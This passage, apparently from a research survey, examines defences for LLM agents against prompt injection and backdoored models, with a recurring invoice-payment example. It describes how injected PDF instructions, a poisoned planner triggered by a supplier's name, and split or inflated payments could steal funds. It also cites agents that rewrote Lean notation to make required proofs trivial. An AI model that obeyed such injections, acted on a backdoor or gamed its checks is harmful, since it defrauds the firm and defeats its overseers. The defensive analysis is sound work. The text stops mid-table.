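where $=_L$ means that an outsider can't tell the two apart. The same calls must therefore produce the same visible results whatever the secrets are. However, an outsider may still learn something from which calls the agent made. A stronger property, noninterference, rules this out too, but Costa and colleagues consider it too strict, because it would essentially forbid publicly visible calls after any call that may have read a secret.

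Labels can also protect secrets when there is no injection attack. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) asked agents to tidy a list of real and invented private records. The agents gave away which records were real by refusing to delete them. This and two similar attacks extracted 44% to 76% of the protected items from an agent whose prompt set out strict consent rules. With FlowSeal, a defence that checks labels outside the model, leakage across all tests was at most 3.3%. The agent still completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative. FlowSeal uses a separate language model to judge whether a message gives a record away, so that part of the check isn't deterministic.

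CaMeL's guarantee can fail when one agent gives orders to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent fetched job applicants' details through a database agent, summarised them and told a third agent to send the summary to a colleague. All three used CaMeL, without additional policies. An instruction planted in the database ended up in the summary, and so in the third agent's orders. That agent's planner treated the orders as a trusted request and added an email to the attacker. On the researchers' benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent. The rate fell to 0.0% when the agents passed untrusted data separately from instructions and kept the data's labels.

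### A test against an attacker who adapts

AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, and fixed attacks had made Meta SecAlign and other defences trained into models look much stronger than they were. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues pointed out that nobody had run a standard test of defences outside the model against attackers who adapt. They then ran such a test on Progent, an external defence that checks the name and arguments of each tool call against a list of rules. The check is deterministic, but a language model writes the rules and can update them during a task.

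The adaptive attack presented the malicious action as a routine, already approved step to try to get the rule-writing model to allow it. Each attempt paired one user task with one injected goal. Without a defence, the attack success rate averaged 25.8%. Progent reduced it to 4.2% against standard attacks and 2.6% against the adaptive one. On banking tasks, the rate was 19.0% without a defence, and Progent reduced it to 1.9% against standard attacks and 3.7% against the adaptive one. The share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls.

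This is weak evidence that such defences withstand a determined attacker. The test used a small, 7-billion-parameter model, eight user tasks in each of three settings, and a single handwritten attack. Softening the injected instruction may also have made the agent less likely to obey it. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, a company building security tools of this kind. Their results don't transfer directly to CaMeL or FIDES, because Progent doesn't track where an argument came from.

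*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the effects of each call with permissions derived from the user's request. In a test, an adaptive search failed to reach any of 30 targets outside those permissions, though with so few targets a true success rate of up to about 10% would still be plausible. A more revealing test would limit the attacker to actions that the policy allows, as in the example of the supplier with the inflated invoice.

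### Machine-checked definitions and verdicts

Noninterference would reject many useful agents, such as an assistant that sends its owner's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker can use a hidden instruction to make it send the calendar, but could have got the same information with an ordinary request. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proposes a definition that accepts this assistant. The definition compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same checks but never obeys untrusted text. The agent is relatively secure if, whenever an attacker can use it to tell two secrets apart, the attacker could also do so with the reference agent. The assistant fails if an injection makes it send a password-reset code that the plan never sends.

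Dongol worked out verdicts for 25 small example agents. Claude models helped write the definitions and proofs in the proof checker Isabelle, which verified every proof.

| Defence | Verdict under relative security |
|---|---|
| Marking untrusted text and telling the model not to obey it | Leaks, unless the model is assumed to comply |
| Withdrawing the tools an injection could use at the first untrusted read, permanently | Secure for every plan |
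| The user approves the next use of a tool | Leaks |
| The user approves the exact call | Secure, unless the attacker can observe timing |
| A planner and a quarantined model, without labels | Leaks |
| The same with CaMeL-style labels | Secure for the plan examined, unless the attacker can see refused requests |
| The same labels, with a plan that branches on a private answer | Leaks |

The result about withdrawing tools assumes that each injection causes a single call, that the model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance, and that the attacker sees messages but not their timing. It corresponds to the trusted-action rule in FIDES with one label for the whole context. Withdrawing tools would be of little use for an invoice agent, which would lose its payment tool when it opened a PDF. The CaMeL-style example has a similar drawback, since it is secure only because the interpreter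 also blocks the honest reply. Relative security doesn't measure usefulness, so an agent that can do nothing satisfies it.

The agent in the last row satisfies explicit secrecy but not noninterference or relative security. Its plan queries the quarantined model, which can see private notes, then sends an outsider a 1 or a 0 depending on the answer. Both messages are public constants, so they pass the label check, but an injected answer can reveal one bit of the notes. If the invoice agent's replies to a supplier depended on a rival's prices in this way, 12 replies could distinguish 4,096 possible prices. CaMeL's strict mode also labels data according to the branch that produced it, which should stop this leak, but Dongol did not model that mode.

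All these verdicts are about leaks of secrets. The proofs don't show that an agent will pay the right account, because sending €4,200 to a thief reveals no secret.

### When the planner is poisoned

Everything described so far assumes a trustworthy planner. Costa and colleagues count the language model among the trusted parts, and Dongol leaves untrusted planners out of scope. CaMeL does protect a backdoored planner from triggers hidden in invoices, because the planner never sees the invoices. But CaMeL can't hide the user's request from the planner, and the request may also contain a trigger. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, an ordinary company name in a file path was an effective trigger.

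Suppose the trigger is the packaging supplier's name. The clerk types the usual request, and the planner writes a program in which one line pays €9,900 to the account ending in 902. No untrusted text is involved. In FIDES, an argument that the model writes inherits the label of its context, which at this point is trusted, so a rule that accepts any trusted account number lets the payment through. CaMeL's interpreter would also carry out the theft, because it runs the planner's program as written.

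Relative security doesn't detect a malicious plan either. The reference agent follows the same plan and leaks the same data, so the agent passes.

The checks that still work are the ones that don't depend on what the planner writes.

| Check | With a poisoned planner |
|---|---|
| The account number has a trusted label | Fails, because the planner's own text counts as trusted |
| The account number came from the supplier register | Holds, but the planner can choose another registered supplier |
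| The plan compares the invoice with the order | Fails, because the planner can leave the comparison out |
| The harness compares every payment with an unpaid order | Holds, if the harness finds the order itself |
| The harness sends payments above €10,000 to a clerk | Holds for each payment, but the planner can make several smaller ones |
| Every recipient may read the message | Holds for labelled contents, but the choice of message can still leak |

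Small differences in a policy matter here. An example policy in Microsoft's account lets an agent send a message whenever the context is trusted, even if some recipients aren't permitted to read the contents. This is reasonable when only the user could have caused the message, but a poisoned planner could read a rival's prices from the firm's trusted records and send them to the packaging supplier.

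The harness can stop the planner from paying an accomplice who is also a registered supplier only if it can identify the supplier the clerk meant. PACE derives permissions from the authenticated request, and no output from the agent's model can extend them. Li and colleagues did not test PACE with a backdoored model, and their attacker controls the model's input but not its weights. The configuration they tested can also restore some blocked calls, so their proofs don't fully cover that configuration. If a language model with the same backdoor interpreted the request, the supplier's name would trigger the backdoor there too. A form on which the clerk selects the supplier from a list would avoid this.

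The firm may not need a planner for routine invoices. Someone could write a program like the one above, have a colleague review it, and let the harness run it every time. The supplier's name would then never reach a model that chooses actions. The model that reads the PDF would still receive the name and could return a false amount, so the comparison with the order would have to stay. Any invoice the program didn't cover would go to the clerk.

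## Requiring a proof before each action

A firm can use a fixed program to pay routine invoices, but may want a model to choose the steps when an invoice doesn't fit the pattern. It can let the model choose freely but require a proof with every payment request that the payment keeps to the firm's limits. This makes a poisoned model less dangerous, because the program's check of the proof doesn't depend on who or what wrote it.

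### Proof-carrying code

George Necula introduced this approach in 1997 as proof-carrying code. Someone who wants a computer to run their program sends it with a proof that it obeys the computer owner's safety rules. The owner checks the proof with a small program and runs the code only if the proof is correct. The sender can be a stranger, since the owner has to trust only the checker and the rules.

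The method relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633 takes trial and error, but a single multiplication confirms that 89 × 97 is an answer. Similarly, a formal proof lists every step, so the checker doesn't have to search for an argument and only confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Even in a logic so rich that no program can decide the truth of every statement, a program can still check any proof it is given. A backdoored model can waste time by submitting bad proofs, but a sound checker will never accept a proof of a false statement.

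### A contract for the invoice agent

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies the method to an agent's tool calls. The contract contains clauses that must hold at every moment and a model of each tool, which lists everything a call might do to the firm's records, including partial results and changes from outside. Only a program called the Airlock, which holds the bank credentials, can execute the tools. For each call, the Airlock forms a statement, called the obligation, that the agent must prove.

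Write $C(s)$ if the records $s$ satisfy the clauses, and $D(i,s,s')$ if a call with input $i$ that starts from $s$ might lead to $s'$. If the agent can see only the part $v$ of the records, its obligation is that every $s$ that matches $v$ and satisfies $C(s)$ also satisfies

$$\exists s'\, D(i,s,s') \;\wedge\; \forall s'\,\big(D(i,s,s') \Rightarrow C(s')\big)$$

The model must list at least one result for the call, and every listed result must satisfy the clauses. Without the first condition, a call that the model did not cover would pass automatically.

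Suppose the firm lets the agent pay small invoices under one clause: payments may total at most €2,000 and may go only to accounts on an approved list. For budgets of this kind, Ciliberto and colleagues use a ledger kept by the Airlock. Entry $j$ in the ledger gives a payee $m_j$ and the most that the payment may cost, $r_j$. The clause is then

$$\sum_j r_j \le 2000 \quad\text{and}\quad m_j \in \text{Approved for every } j$$

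The payment tool writes the ledger entry before it contacts the payment provider, because the provider may charge the account before its reply arrives.

The ledger stands at €1,150 when the packaging supplier sends an invoice for €600:

1. The agent requests a payment of €600 to the account ending in 417 and attaches a proof.
2. The Airlock forms the obligation. The tool's model allows two results, an unchanged ledger or a ledger with the new entry.
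3. The proof covers both. The unchanged ledger already satisfies the clause. The new entry brings the total to €1,750, and the account is on the list.
4. The checker accepts the proof, and the Airlock records the entry and sends the payment instruction.

The next PDF contains a hidden instruction to pay €240 to the account ending in 902, and the agent requests the payment. This would bring the total to €1,990, which is within the budget, but the account isn't on the list. The obligation is false, so no valid proof exists, and the Airlock returns an error without contacting the provider. The check doesn't depend on detecting the injection or on why the agent made the request.

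An agent might also try to use one ledger reading twice. With the ledger at €1,150, it could prepare two payments of €600, each with a correct proof, although together they would bring the total to €2,350. The Airlock prevents this by accepting only proofs based on a reading taken after the most recent payment.

For this clause, checking the obligation takes one addition and one list lookup, which a few lines of harness code could do without a proof. Proofs become useful when the safe actions are harder to describe. In the main example by Ciliberto and colleagues, an agent books three hotel nights on a budget of €2,000. A rule that caps each night at €600 is safe but rejects nights at €900, €500 and €500, which total €1,900. A running total would accept them, but somebody has to think of that rule and show that it is safe. For some clauses, no program can decide every case. Ciliberto and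 colleagues prove that any safe rule using the same information and tool models can accept only calls whose obligation is true, so requiring the obligation itself rejects no more calls than necessary.

### What the theorem assumes

The main theorem is that the intended protection holds in the real world from the start of the contract until it closes, for every sequence of requests and proofs and every agent, even one that is careless, hijacked or backdoored. The theorem's proof is by induction. The contract starts only when its clauses hold. After that, the Airlock either takes a control step already proved safe or executes a call with an accepted proof. Both preserve the clauses, so they still hold when the next step begins.

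To extend the bound from the ledger to the bank account, let $a_j$ be the amount charged for payment $j$ and $u_j$ the limit in the instruction the provider received. If $a_j \le u_j \le r_j$ for every payment, the total charged is at most the ledger total, and therefore at most €2,000. This total includes charges that arrive after the contract closes.

The theorem has seven assumptions:

| Assumption | Meaning for the invoice agent | A way it could fail |
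|---|---|---|
| Sound checker | Every accepted proof is correct | The checker has a bug |
| Complete tool models | The models include everything that can happen to the ledger during a call | Another program also writes to the ledger |
| Safe start and control | The Airlock's own steps respect the clauses | A closing fee paid by the Airlock exceeds the budget |
| Faithful execution | The Airlock sends exactly the payment that the proof covers | Something changes the account number after the check |
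| Accurate records | Charges never exceed the amounts in the ledger | The provider adds a fee |
| Adequate clauses | The clauses give the protection that the firm wants | The list contains names, but the bank pays by account number |
| Isolation | The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent finds a copy of the bank credentials |

The checker is probably the easiest part to trust, because it is small and the firm can require several independent checkers to agree. The statement it checks is riskier. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a case where AI agents changed the notation in a system that accepted proofs in Lean, so that what looked like the required statement became trivial to prove. The Airlock therefore builds the statement itself and takes only the proof from the agent.

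Isolation is harder in an ordinary office. If the agent can also log in to the bank through a browser, it can make payments without a proof. The firm has to keep the bank credentials away from every process that runs for the agent. Adding direct payments to the tool models wouldn't solve the problem, because every call would then have a possible result that breaks the clause, and the Airlock would refuse every payment. A poisoned code package in the Airlock would be worse, since it could use the credentials directly. If an outside company runs the agent's model, isolation doesn't keep data private from that company, because it receives whatever the agent reads.

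The accuracy of the records depends partly on the payment provider. If the provider may add a €15 fee to a €600 payment, the ledger must reserve €615. The firm can test this and write it into its agreement with the provider, but it can't prove how another company's system will behave. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest listing each condition like this with the evidence for it, the party responsible, and what happens if it fails.

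### What a backdoored agent can still do

Suppose the agent has a backdoor and the attacker's accomplice is an approved supplier. The accomplice sends a false invoice for €850 when the ledger stands at €1,150. The payment brings the total to exactly €2,000 and goes to an approved account, so the agent can write a correct proof and the Airlock pays. If the agent had done this from the start, the accomplice could have taken the whole €2,000. With the clause, the firm at least knows the most it can lose under this contract.

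If the contract also required a matching order and delivery record that the agent can't edit, the accomplice would have to forge those too.

Clauses of this kind don't make the agent do its work. A backdoored agent could leave urgent invoices unpaid, or use up the budget on genuine invoices that aren't due for months. The Airlock can start closing the contract in time for a deadline, but it can't make payments that the agent failed to request.

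Some clauses need judgement, such as whether a vague description on an invoice matches the order. Ciliberto and colleagues let the parties to a contract appoint an "expert" for these clauses, such as a particular model with a fixed prompt, and treat its recorded verdict as true. In one of their examples, an agent wants to book a hotel that pays the agent's owner a commission. The contract requires a rating of 7 out of 10, but the expert gives the hotel a 5. When the agent asks again, it gets the same recorded 5. Reusing the recorded verdict stops an agent from repeating a question until it gets the answer it wants, but a supplier could still write a description that misleads the expert.

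### Letting a solver decide

*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does not require the agent to write proofs. The agent submits its action in a fixed format, and ordinary code translates it into a logical formula. A solver then checks whether the action, the current state and the firm's rules are consistent with one another. The system allows the action if they are and blocks it if they are not.

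Consistency with the rules is a weaker condition than the obligation in a proof-carrying contract. Suppose the ledger stands at €1,980, the limit is €2,000, and the agent requests a €10 payment with an unknown fee of up to €50. A simple consistency check would allow the payment because the fee could be zero, even though the total could reach €2,040. The obligation must hold for every possible fee, so it would be false. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that each action has exactly one result and no side effects outside the model. For payments with uncertain fees, the formula in their design would have to use the highest possible fee.

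Wu and colleagues tested the system on transfers with a daily limit of 500. The attacks either split a large transfer into small ones or tried to change the limit. With each of five models as the attacking agent, the solver blocked every attack and no legitimate transfers. A rule that judged each call separately caught only half the attacks for four of the models, and a language model acting as judge caught between 43% and 100%, depending on the attacking model. Wu and colleagues describe these tests as illustrations of the mechanism, not as a benchmark. The comparison favours the solver, since an ordinary rule that kept a running total would presumably have caught the split transfers too.

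For the invoice agent's clause, a solver is probably more practical, since the arithmetic is simple and the agent doesn't have to prove anything. But a contract that requires proofs can include clauses that no solver could decide in general. Both approaches depend on the rules people write. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that if an important rule is missing, an agent can exploit the omission while satisfying all the others.

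### Rules that depend on uncertain judgements

Suppose the firm forbids the agent to send confidential data to suppliers. A classifier that sometimes makes mistakes may decide which files are confidential. Treating each of its answers as a plain yes or no discards this uncertainty, so several small risks can pass unnoticed. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that instead calculates an upper limit on the overall risk and blocks the action if that limit is too high.

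Their worked example also fits the invoice agent. The agent redacts a contract, combines it with a price list, and sends the result to a supplier. The contract has a 90% chance of being confidential, the redaction tool has a 10% chance of failing, and the price list has a 20% chance of being confidential. If these events are independent, the contract leaks with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the chance of any leak is

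$$0.09 + 0.2 - 0.09 \times 0.2 = 0.272$$

But the events may not be independent. The tool might fail only on confidential contracts, which raises the first risk to 0.1. If those failures never coincide with a confidential price list, the two risks add up to 0.3. A firm that blocks messages with a risk of 30% or more would then block this one, but would send it if it assumed the events were independent.

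Finding the exact worst case requires considering every combination of events, and each new uncertain fact doubles the number of combinations. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore track only the probabilities of single events and pairs. For the probabilities supplied, their estimate of the risk is never lower than the true worst case, but it can be higher, so the system may block a safe message.

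On short command-line sessions with a 50% threshold, the method blocked exactly the sessions the full calculation would have blocked. Assuming independence caught only 70% of those sessions, as did the best version of the yes-or-no approach. But the researchers generated the probabilities at random, so this test shows that the approximation is accurate, not that the method stops real leaks.

The guarantee also assumes that attackers can't make the classifier or the redaction tool fail more often. An attacker would try to do that by wording a document so that the classifier misjudges it.

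Long sessions cause a different problem. If the agent combines 50 files, each with a 2% chance of being confidential, the worst-case risk that at least one is confidential is 100%, because the 2% chances might never overlap and would then add up. Assuming independence gives about 64%. Without knowing how these risks are related, a strict firm would have to block nearly every message at the end of a long session.

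### A correct proof of an incomplete specification

Koomullil's test of agent actions shows how much can get past a gate that enforces its rules correctly. An agent based on GPT-5 carried out file-management tasks, and the gate checked each action against rules about locations, owners, ages and the number of deletions. Koomullil had planned to use prompt injections, but GPT-5 did not follow more than 95% of them in a preliminary check. He instead inserted 18 unsafe actions directly, so that testing the gate did not depend on the agent following an injection.

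| Gate | Unsafe actions blocked |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 18 |
| List of forbidden patterns | 5 of 18 (28%) |
| Formal rules | 12 of 18 (67%) |

Koomullil's target was 95%. With only 18 actions, the true rate for the formal rules could plausibly be between 44% and 89%. The gate blocked none of six legitimate actions that changed or deleted files.

The six misses came from the specification. Five were deletions within a limit of five, and the gate correctly blocked the sixth deletion in that series. The other miss was the move of a recently changed file, which passed because the rules for moving files deliberately left out the age check. Every action that passed satisfied all the rules that applied to it, so the proof that the gate enforces its rules was still correct. A person can still lose files to deletions that pass because they are within the limit, and the false invoice for €850 passes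 for the same reason. The five permitted deletions arguably should not count as failures, and without them the gate blocked 12 of 13.

Someone at the firm has to turn "don't let the agent lose our money" into formal clauses. A finance manager who knows which payments are acceptable may not be able to read formal notation, and a programmer may not know that suppliers sometimes send the same invoice twice. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates, so every booking could satisfy the contract and the trip would still be useless.

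They propose that AI models draft the clauses, explain them in plain language, and look for results that the clauses allow but nobody wants. For the invoice agent, this might turn up a duplicate payment, or an agent that adds a new account to the approved list and then pays it. The firm could then forbid both. Nobody has yet measured how well this works. The drafting model could also be poisoned and leave out an important clause, so a different model should probably search for gaps and a person should approve the final text. Reviewed templates would help, because many firms need the same few clauses about budgets, payees and orders.

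### Delays and refused payments

The checks themselves can be fast. In tests by Wu and colleagues, the solver took an average of 0.44 milliseconds, not counting the time the agent needs to write the action, while a language model judge took about 15 seconds. The probabilistic method took an average of 221 to 303 milliseconds on agent tasks, and about 1.9 seconds on a set of security problems with more complicated dependencies.

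Ciliberto and colleagues don't report how long it takes to find proofs. Existing tools in Lean can handle the arithmetic for a simple budget, so a €600 payment should cause little delay. A complicated clause might need a long search, and the reading the proof relies on can expire before the search ends. If that happens, the agent has to start again from a newer reading or send the invoice to a clerk.

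A gate can also block safe payments. For example, the ledger never removes or lowers an entry, because a payment that seems to have failed may still go through. Suppose the €600 payment times out and the clerk pays the supplier by hand. If the provider never processed the original instruction, the agent has spent only €1,150, but the ledger still shows €1,750, so the Airlock will block payment of a genuine €300 invoice.

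If this happens often, the clerk gets a long queue of harmless requests and may start approving them without reading them. Ciliberto and colleagues recommend reporting completed tasks and rejected calls alongside violations in any evaluation.

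## How guarantees combine across the layers

A firm would probably protect its payments with several defences, but combining them does not by itself produce a guarantee for the whole agent. Every certificate depends on assumptions, and the combined guarantee holds only if something else in the system makes those assumptions true. Ideally, the conclusion of each certificate establishes an assumption of the next.

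### Matching conclusions to assumptions

SMSR, Sharma's memory defence, comes close to this. The 10.4% bound from its voting step assumes that only one of the 20 candidate entries is poisoned, and a second would raise the bound to 40.2%. Someone who broke into the database could add a hundred poisoned entries, but the signing step excludes them.

The match is incomplete because the server also signs any false notes the agent itself writes. A supplier who sends enough emails could get several such notes among the candidates. Sharma suggests catching near-duplicates as the agent writes them. A stricter harness could admit at most one candidate per outside source, so one dishonest supplier would count as one poisoned entry however many emails he sent.

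Sharma objects on similar grounds to using RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG for agent memory, because both assume a limit on poisoned documents and nothing in a growing memory enforces one.

The certificate for a vote over fine-tuned models assumes a clean base model, so it doesn't apply when the models share a poisoned one. Fine-tuning can leave the poison in place, as it did with the pretraining backdoor planted by Hu and colleagues. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes another surviving backdoor, triggered by the length of the input, that makes a model leak its developer's standing instructions. After clean fine-tuning on an unrelated news-sorting task, the attack still worked about 40% of the time. The model's accuracy on the new task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean base.

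Taking a vote among several models doesn't help if they all fail on the same 40% of inputs that contain the trigger. Signing the base model proves only which file the vendor started from.

Combining datasets can also invalidate a reassuring test result. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found small sets of poisoned examples that failed to create a backdoor on their own but reliably created one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. In their toy model, the clean examples resolve an ambiguity about which feature goes with the bad behaviour, which helps the model identify the trigger. A vendor could therefore train a test model on a suspicious batch, find nothing wrong, and still create a backdoor by merging the batch with its own data. Filters that judge each example separately can also miss this danger.

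### Adding up failure probabilities

If a defence works only when an earlier one has worked, their risks add. If someone forges a memory signature with probability $a$, and the vote fails despite sound signatures with probability $b$, the total risk is at most $a+b$. For SMSR, $a$ is negligible and the total stays at about 10.4%. If an attacker instead has to defeat two separate defences with failure probabilities $a$ and $b$, the risk is $ab$ when they fail independently, but it can be as high as the smaller of $a$ and $b$ when they don't.

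The 10.4% also applies to a single query. Over 20 queries with independent failures, it allows a probability of at least one malicious answer of up to

$$1-(1-0.104)^{20} \approx 0.89$$

This is an upper bound because it assumes that a poisoned entry is among the candidates every time and corrupts every draw that includes it. Independence is a reasonable assumption because the harness makes fresh random draws for each query. Without independence, the only guaranteed bound is the sum of the 20 risks, which is uninformative because it exceeds 100%.

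Seven draws per query instead of five would lower the single-query bound to 7.1%, but the bound over 20 queries would still be about 77%. To keep the risk over 20 queries below 5%, the firm would need a bound of about 0.26% per query. With five draws, that would require 77 candidate notes, and few firms have that many relevant notes about one supplier.

### A budget for a chain of components

Some certificates limit the size of a change instead of a probability. Koomullil gives a formula for chaining them, in which two numbers describe each component. The margin $m$ is the largest change in its input that the component's certificate covers. The gain $g$ is the most by which the component can multiply a change before passing it on. The final decision provably stays the same for any change to the original input smaller than

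$$B = \min_i \frac{m_i}{\prod_{j<i} g_j}$$

Suppose an invoice passes through three components with margins of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the first two have gains of 2 and 3. At the original input, these margins correspond to changes of 0.2, 0.3/2 = 0.15 and 0.5/(2 × 3) ≈ 0.083. The budget is the smallest of these, about 0.083. A change of 0.08 grows to 0.16 and then 0.48, which stays within every margin. A change of 0.09 grows to 0.18 and then 0.54, which exceeds the third component's margin of 0.5.

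The formula also shows where an improvement would help. Doubling the first margin would not change the budget, while doubling the last would raise it to 0.15. A component that only makes a yes-or-no decision has a gain of zero if the change is too small to flip the decision, so the margins after it don't limit the budget. In Koomullil's seven-part example, one late component has a margin of 0.08, but the budget is 0.12 because an earlier decision stops the change from reaching that component.

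The theorem covers only attacks that alter the original input. Suppose an attacker changes the scan by 0.05, well within the budget, and also plants a document that shifts the second component's input by 0.1. That input can then change by up to 0.2 in total, and the third component's by up to 0.6, which is too much for the guarantee to hold.

Each component's guarantee must also use the same unit of measurement as the next one's. Nobody knows how to convert a number of poisoned training examples into a distance between embeddings, so the formula can't combine a vote over shards with a certificate for retrieval. For text, Koomullil certifies the search component only against a declared list of rewordings. The method also requires that edits that change the meaning move the embedding further than harmless rewordings do. In tests, this was true of 98–100% of long paragraphs but only 20–30% of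 short, deliberately difficult queries, and an agent looking up a supplier is likely to use short queries. A proof checker has verified the theorem for two components, but longer chains so far have only a written proof.

### Failures with a common cause

Several models that make independent mistakes can outvote the one that is wrong. In practice they often make the same mistakes, because they learned from much the same web text or come from the same developer. A common estimate of how many independent votes $N$ models are worth is

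$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the average correlation between the errors of two models. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) uses it for repeated attempts by a single model at competition mathematics, where eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 2.6 votes. Giving each attempt a different reasoning strategy did not solve the problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.391 among nine models used as judges, which makes them worth 2.18 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, though fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

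A vote can be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Using more accurate models doesn't necessarily fix this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among accurate models, and among models that shared a developer or base architecture.

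The accuracy of any vote among models is limited by how often they all fail together, and correlations between pairs of models are not enough to determine that rate. For example, if three models are each wrong half the time and no two models' errors are correlated, all three could be wrong on an eighth of the questions, a quarter of them, or none. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) therefore recommends measuring joint failures directly. On one mathematics benchmark, all 17 models failed on 5.2% of problems. On a set of 130 graduate science questions, at least one of 52 models answered each question correctly.

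These measurements cover errors that no attacker caused. Models with the same backdoor might make quite different errors on ordinary questions and still all give the attacker's answer when the trigger appears, so a low measured correlation between their errors is no evidence against a shared backdoor.

The certificate for voting over shards avoids part of this problem because it counts the votes an attacker could change instead of assuming that errors are independent. It still depends on each poisoned example reaching only one voter.

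### Repeating the same check

Suppose a filter misses 10% of malicious texts, and the harness applies it at five points. If the misses were independent, only 0.001% of malicious texts would get past all five. If the filter sees the same text each time and judges it the same way, 10% still get through.

*Adversarial Intent is a Latent Variable* (Singh, Pahuja and colleagues, February 2026) states as a theorem that when detections are perfectly correlated, the chance that at least one of many checks catches an attack equals the chance that the first one does. The theorem nearly restates its assumption, but a firm could easily make the mistake of installing the same filter in five places and counting it as five layers of defence.

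In one system, a language model can check the user's query, the choice of tool, the retrieved documents, the tools' output and the final answer. It can also keep a running summary of anything suspicious. The table shows how often attacks using poisoned documents succeeded.

| Checks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 76.5% |
| Final answer only, no memory of earlier checks | 56.7% (derived from the theorem) |
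| All five points, no memory of earlier checks | 56.7% |
| Final answer only, with running summary | 43.9% |
| All five points, with running summary | 30.3% |

Singh and colleagues' experiment shows that the summary helped and that, with a summary, more checks helped further. They did not measure the 56.7% for a single check without memory, so this doesn't confirm that the other four checks were useless. The full system had a success rate of 15.7% against poisoned documents in the main evaluation, so the ablation in the table probably used different conditions.

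The system was much less effective against attacks that steer an agent to the wrong tool, reducing their success rate from 82.1% to 63.5%. Singh and colleagues recommend fixed rules against these attacks, such as lists of permitted tools.

### Agreement among several agents

The firm could have several agents examine each payment and follow the majority. A group of $2f+1$ agents can outvote $f$ faulty ones if the others all give the right answer and a trusted program counts the votes. If the agents have to reach agreement by exchanging unsigned messages, the group needs at least $3f+1$ agents, according to classical results from around 1980. Researchers call an agent that may behave in any way "Byzantine".

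Both numbers assume a limit on how many members are faulty. If each of seven agents has an independent 5% chance of being compromised, the probability that an attacker controls a majority is about 0.02%. If all seven run on one base model that has a 5% chance of containing a backdoor, that probability is 5%, and adding more agents doesn't reduce it.

Chu argues that the classical guarantees don't carry over to language models, whose outputs vary and whose reasoning nobody can inspect. Chu also argues that the number of compromised agents can grow as one infects another. The first objection matters less if ordinary software counts votes on something exact, such as an account number. The second applies to any vote among agents that read each other's messages.

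Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested whether agents can reach agreement by talking. Each honest agent started with a number from 0 to 50, and the group had up to 50 rounds to settle on one of those numbers. No agent had any reason to prefer a particular number. Even with no malicious members, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Groups of 16 did worse than groups of four. Warning the larger model that malicious members might exist lowered its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

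Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four malicious agents to a group of eight honest ones. The groups reached agreement less often, but they usually ran out of time rather than settling on a bad value. For the invoice agent, that would mean a late payment more often than a stolen one. The experiment used small models and a single malicious strategy, so the results could differ with a cleverer attacker or a better model.

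Groups can also agree on a wrong answer. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested a group of seven agents: four strong, two weak and one malicious. The group used an existing method in which each agent reports its confidence and the others give confident answers more weight. The malicious agent always reported full confidence. On commonsense questions, with every agent connected to every other, discussion cut the group's average accuracy from 69.0% to 14.3%.

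In their method, each agent scores the answers it receives, drops up to $F$ of those that score below its own answer, and revises its answer using the rest. Average accuracy stayed at 69.5%. This test had only 30 commonsense questions. But on 100 mathematics problems, the existing method also lost accuracy, falling from 52.7% to 42.3%, while theirs went from 53.7% to 54.1%.

Lee and colleagues prove that dropping $F$ answers per agent can't split the network, and that every answer an agent keeps scores at least as well as the worst answer from a reliable agent. The proof assumes that no reliable agent is connected to more than $F$ faulty ones. It also requires a well-connected network, in which, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with $F+1$ or more connections outside that group. However, the scores come from language models, so the proof doesn't establish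 that the remaining answers are correct. If the agents share a blind spot, they will all give the same wrong answer a high score. Neither experiment gave several agents the same backdoor.

### Messages that carry evidence

A vote is unnecessary when a record can settle the question. Suppose a purchasing agent tells the payment agent that a clerk has approved a €4,200 payment to the packaging supplier. An ordinary signature would prove that the purchasing agent sent the message, but that agent may be compromised.

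The protocol in *Proof-Carrying Messages* (*PCM*; Ghosh, October 2026) attaches evidence to the claims in an agent's messages. A service called the signer, which the agent can't control, records the agent's tool calls and human approvals in a log that allows additions but no changes. A message includes the relevant log records, and the receiver checks them against keys it already trusts. This check marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed, and an agent's own report of what it did never counts as proof.

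The first version supports four claims: a test command succeeded, a named person approved something, the agent reached a particular website, or it wrote a particular file. Agents can also pass on permissions, which start from a person's approval and can only become narrower at each step. This would help with a weakness that Peters-Gill and colleagues found in chains of CaMeL agents, where one agent treated another's corrupted orders as a trusted request. The receiving agent could require an approval that covers the action.

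Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages, 712 of them lies.

| Receiver's checks | Lies accepted |
|---|---|
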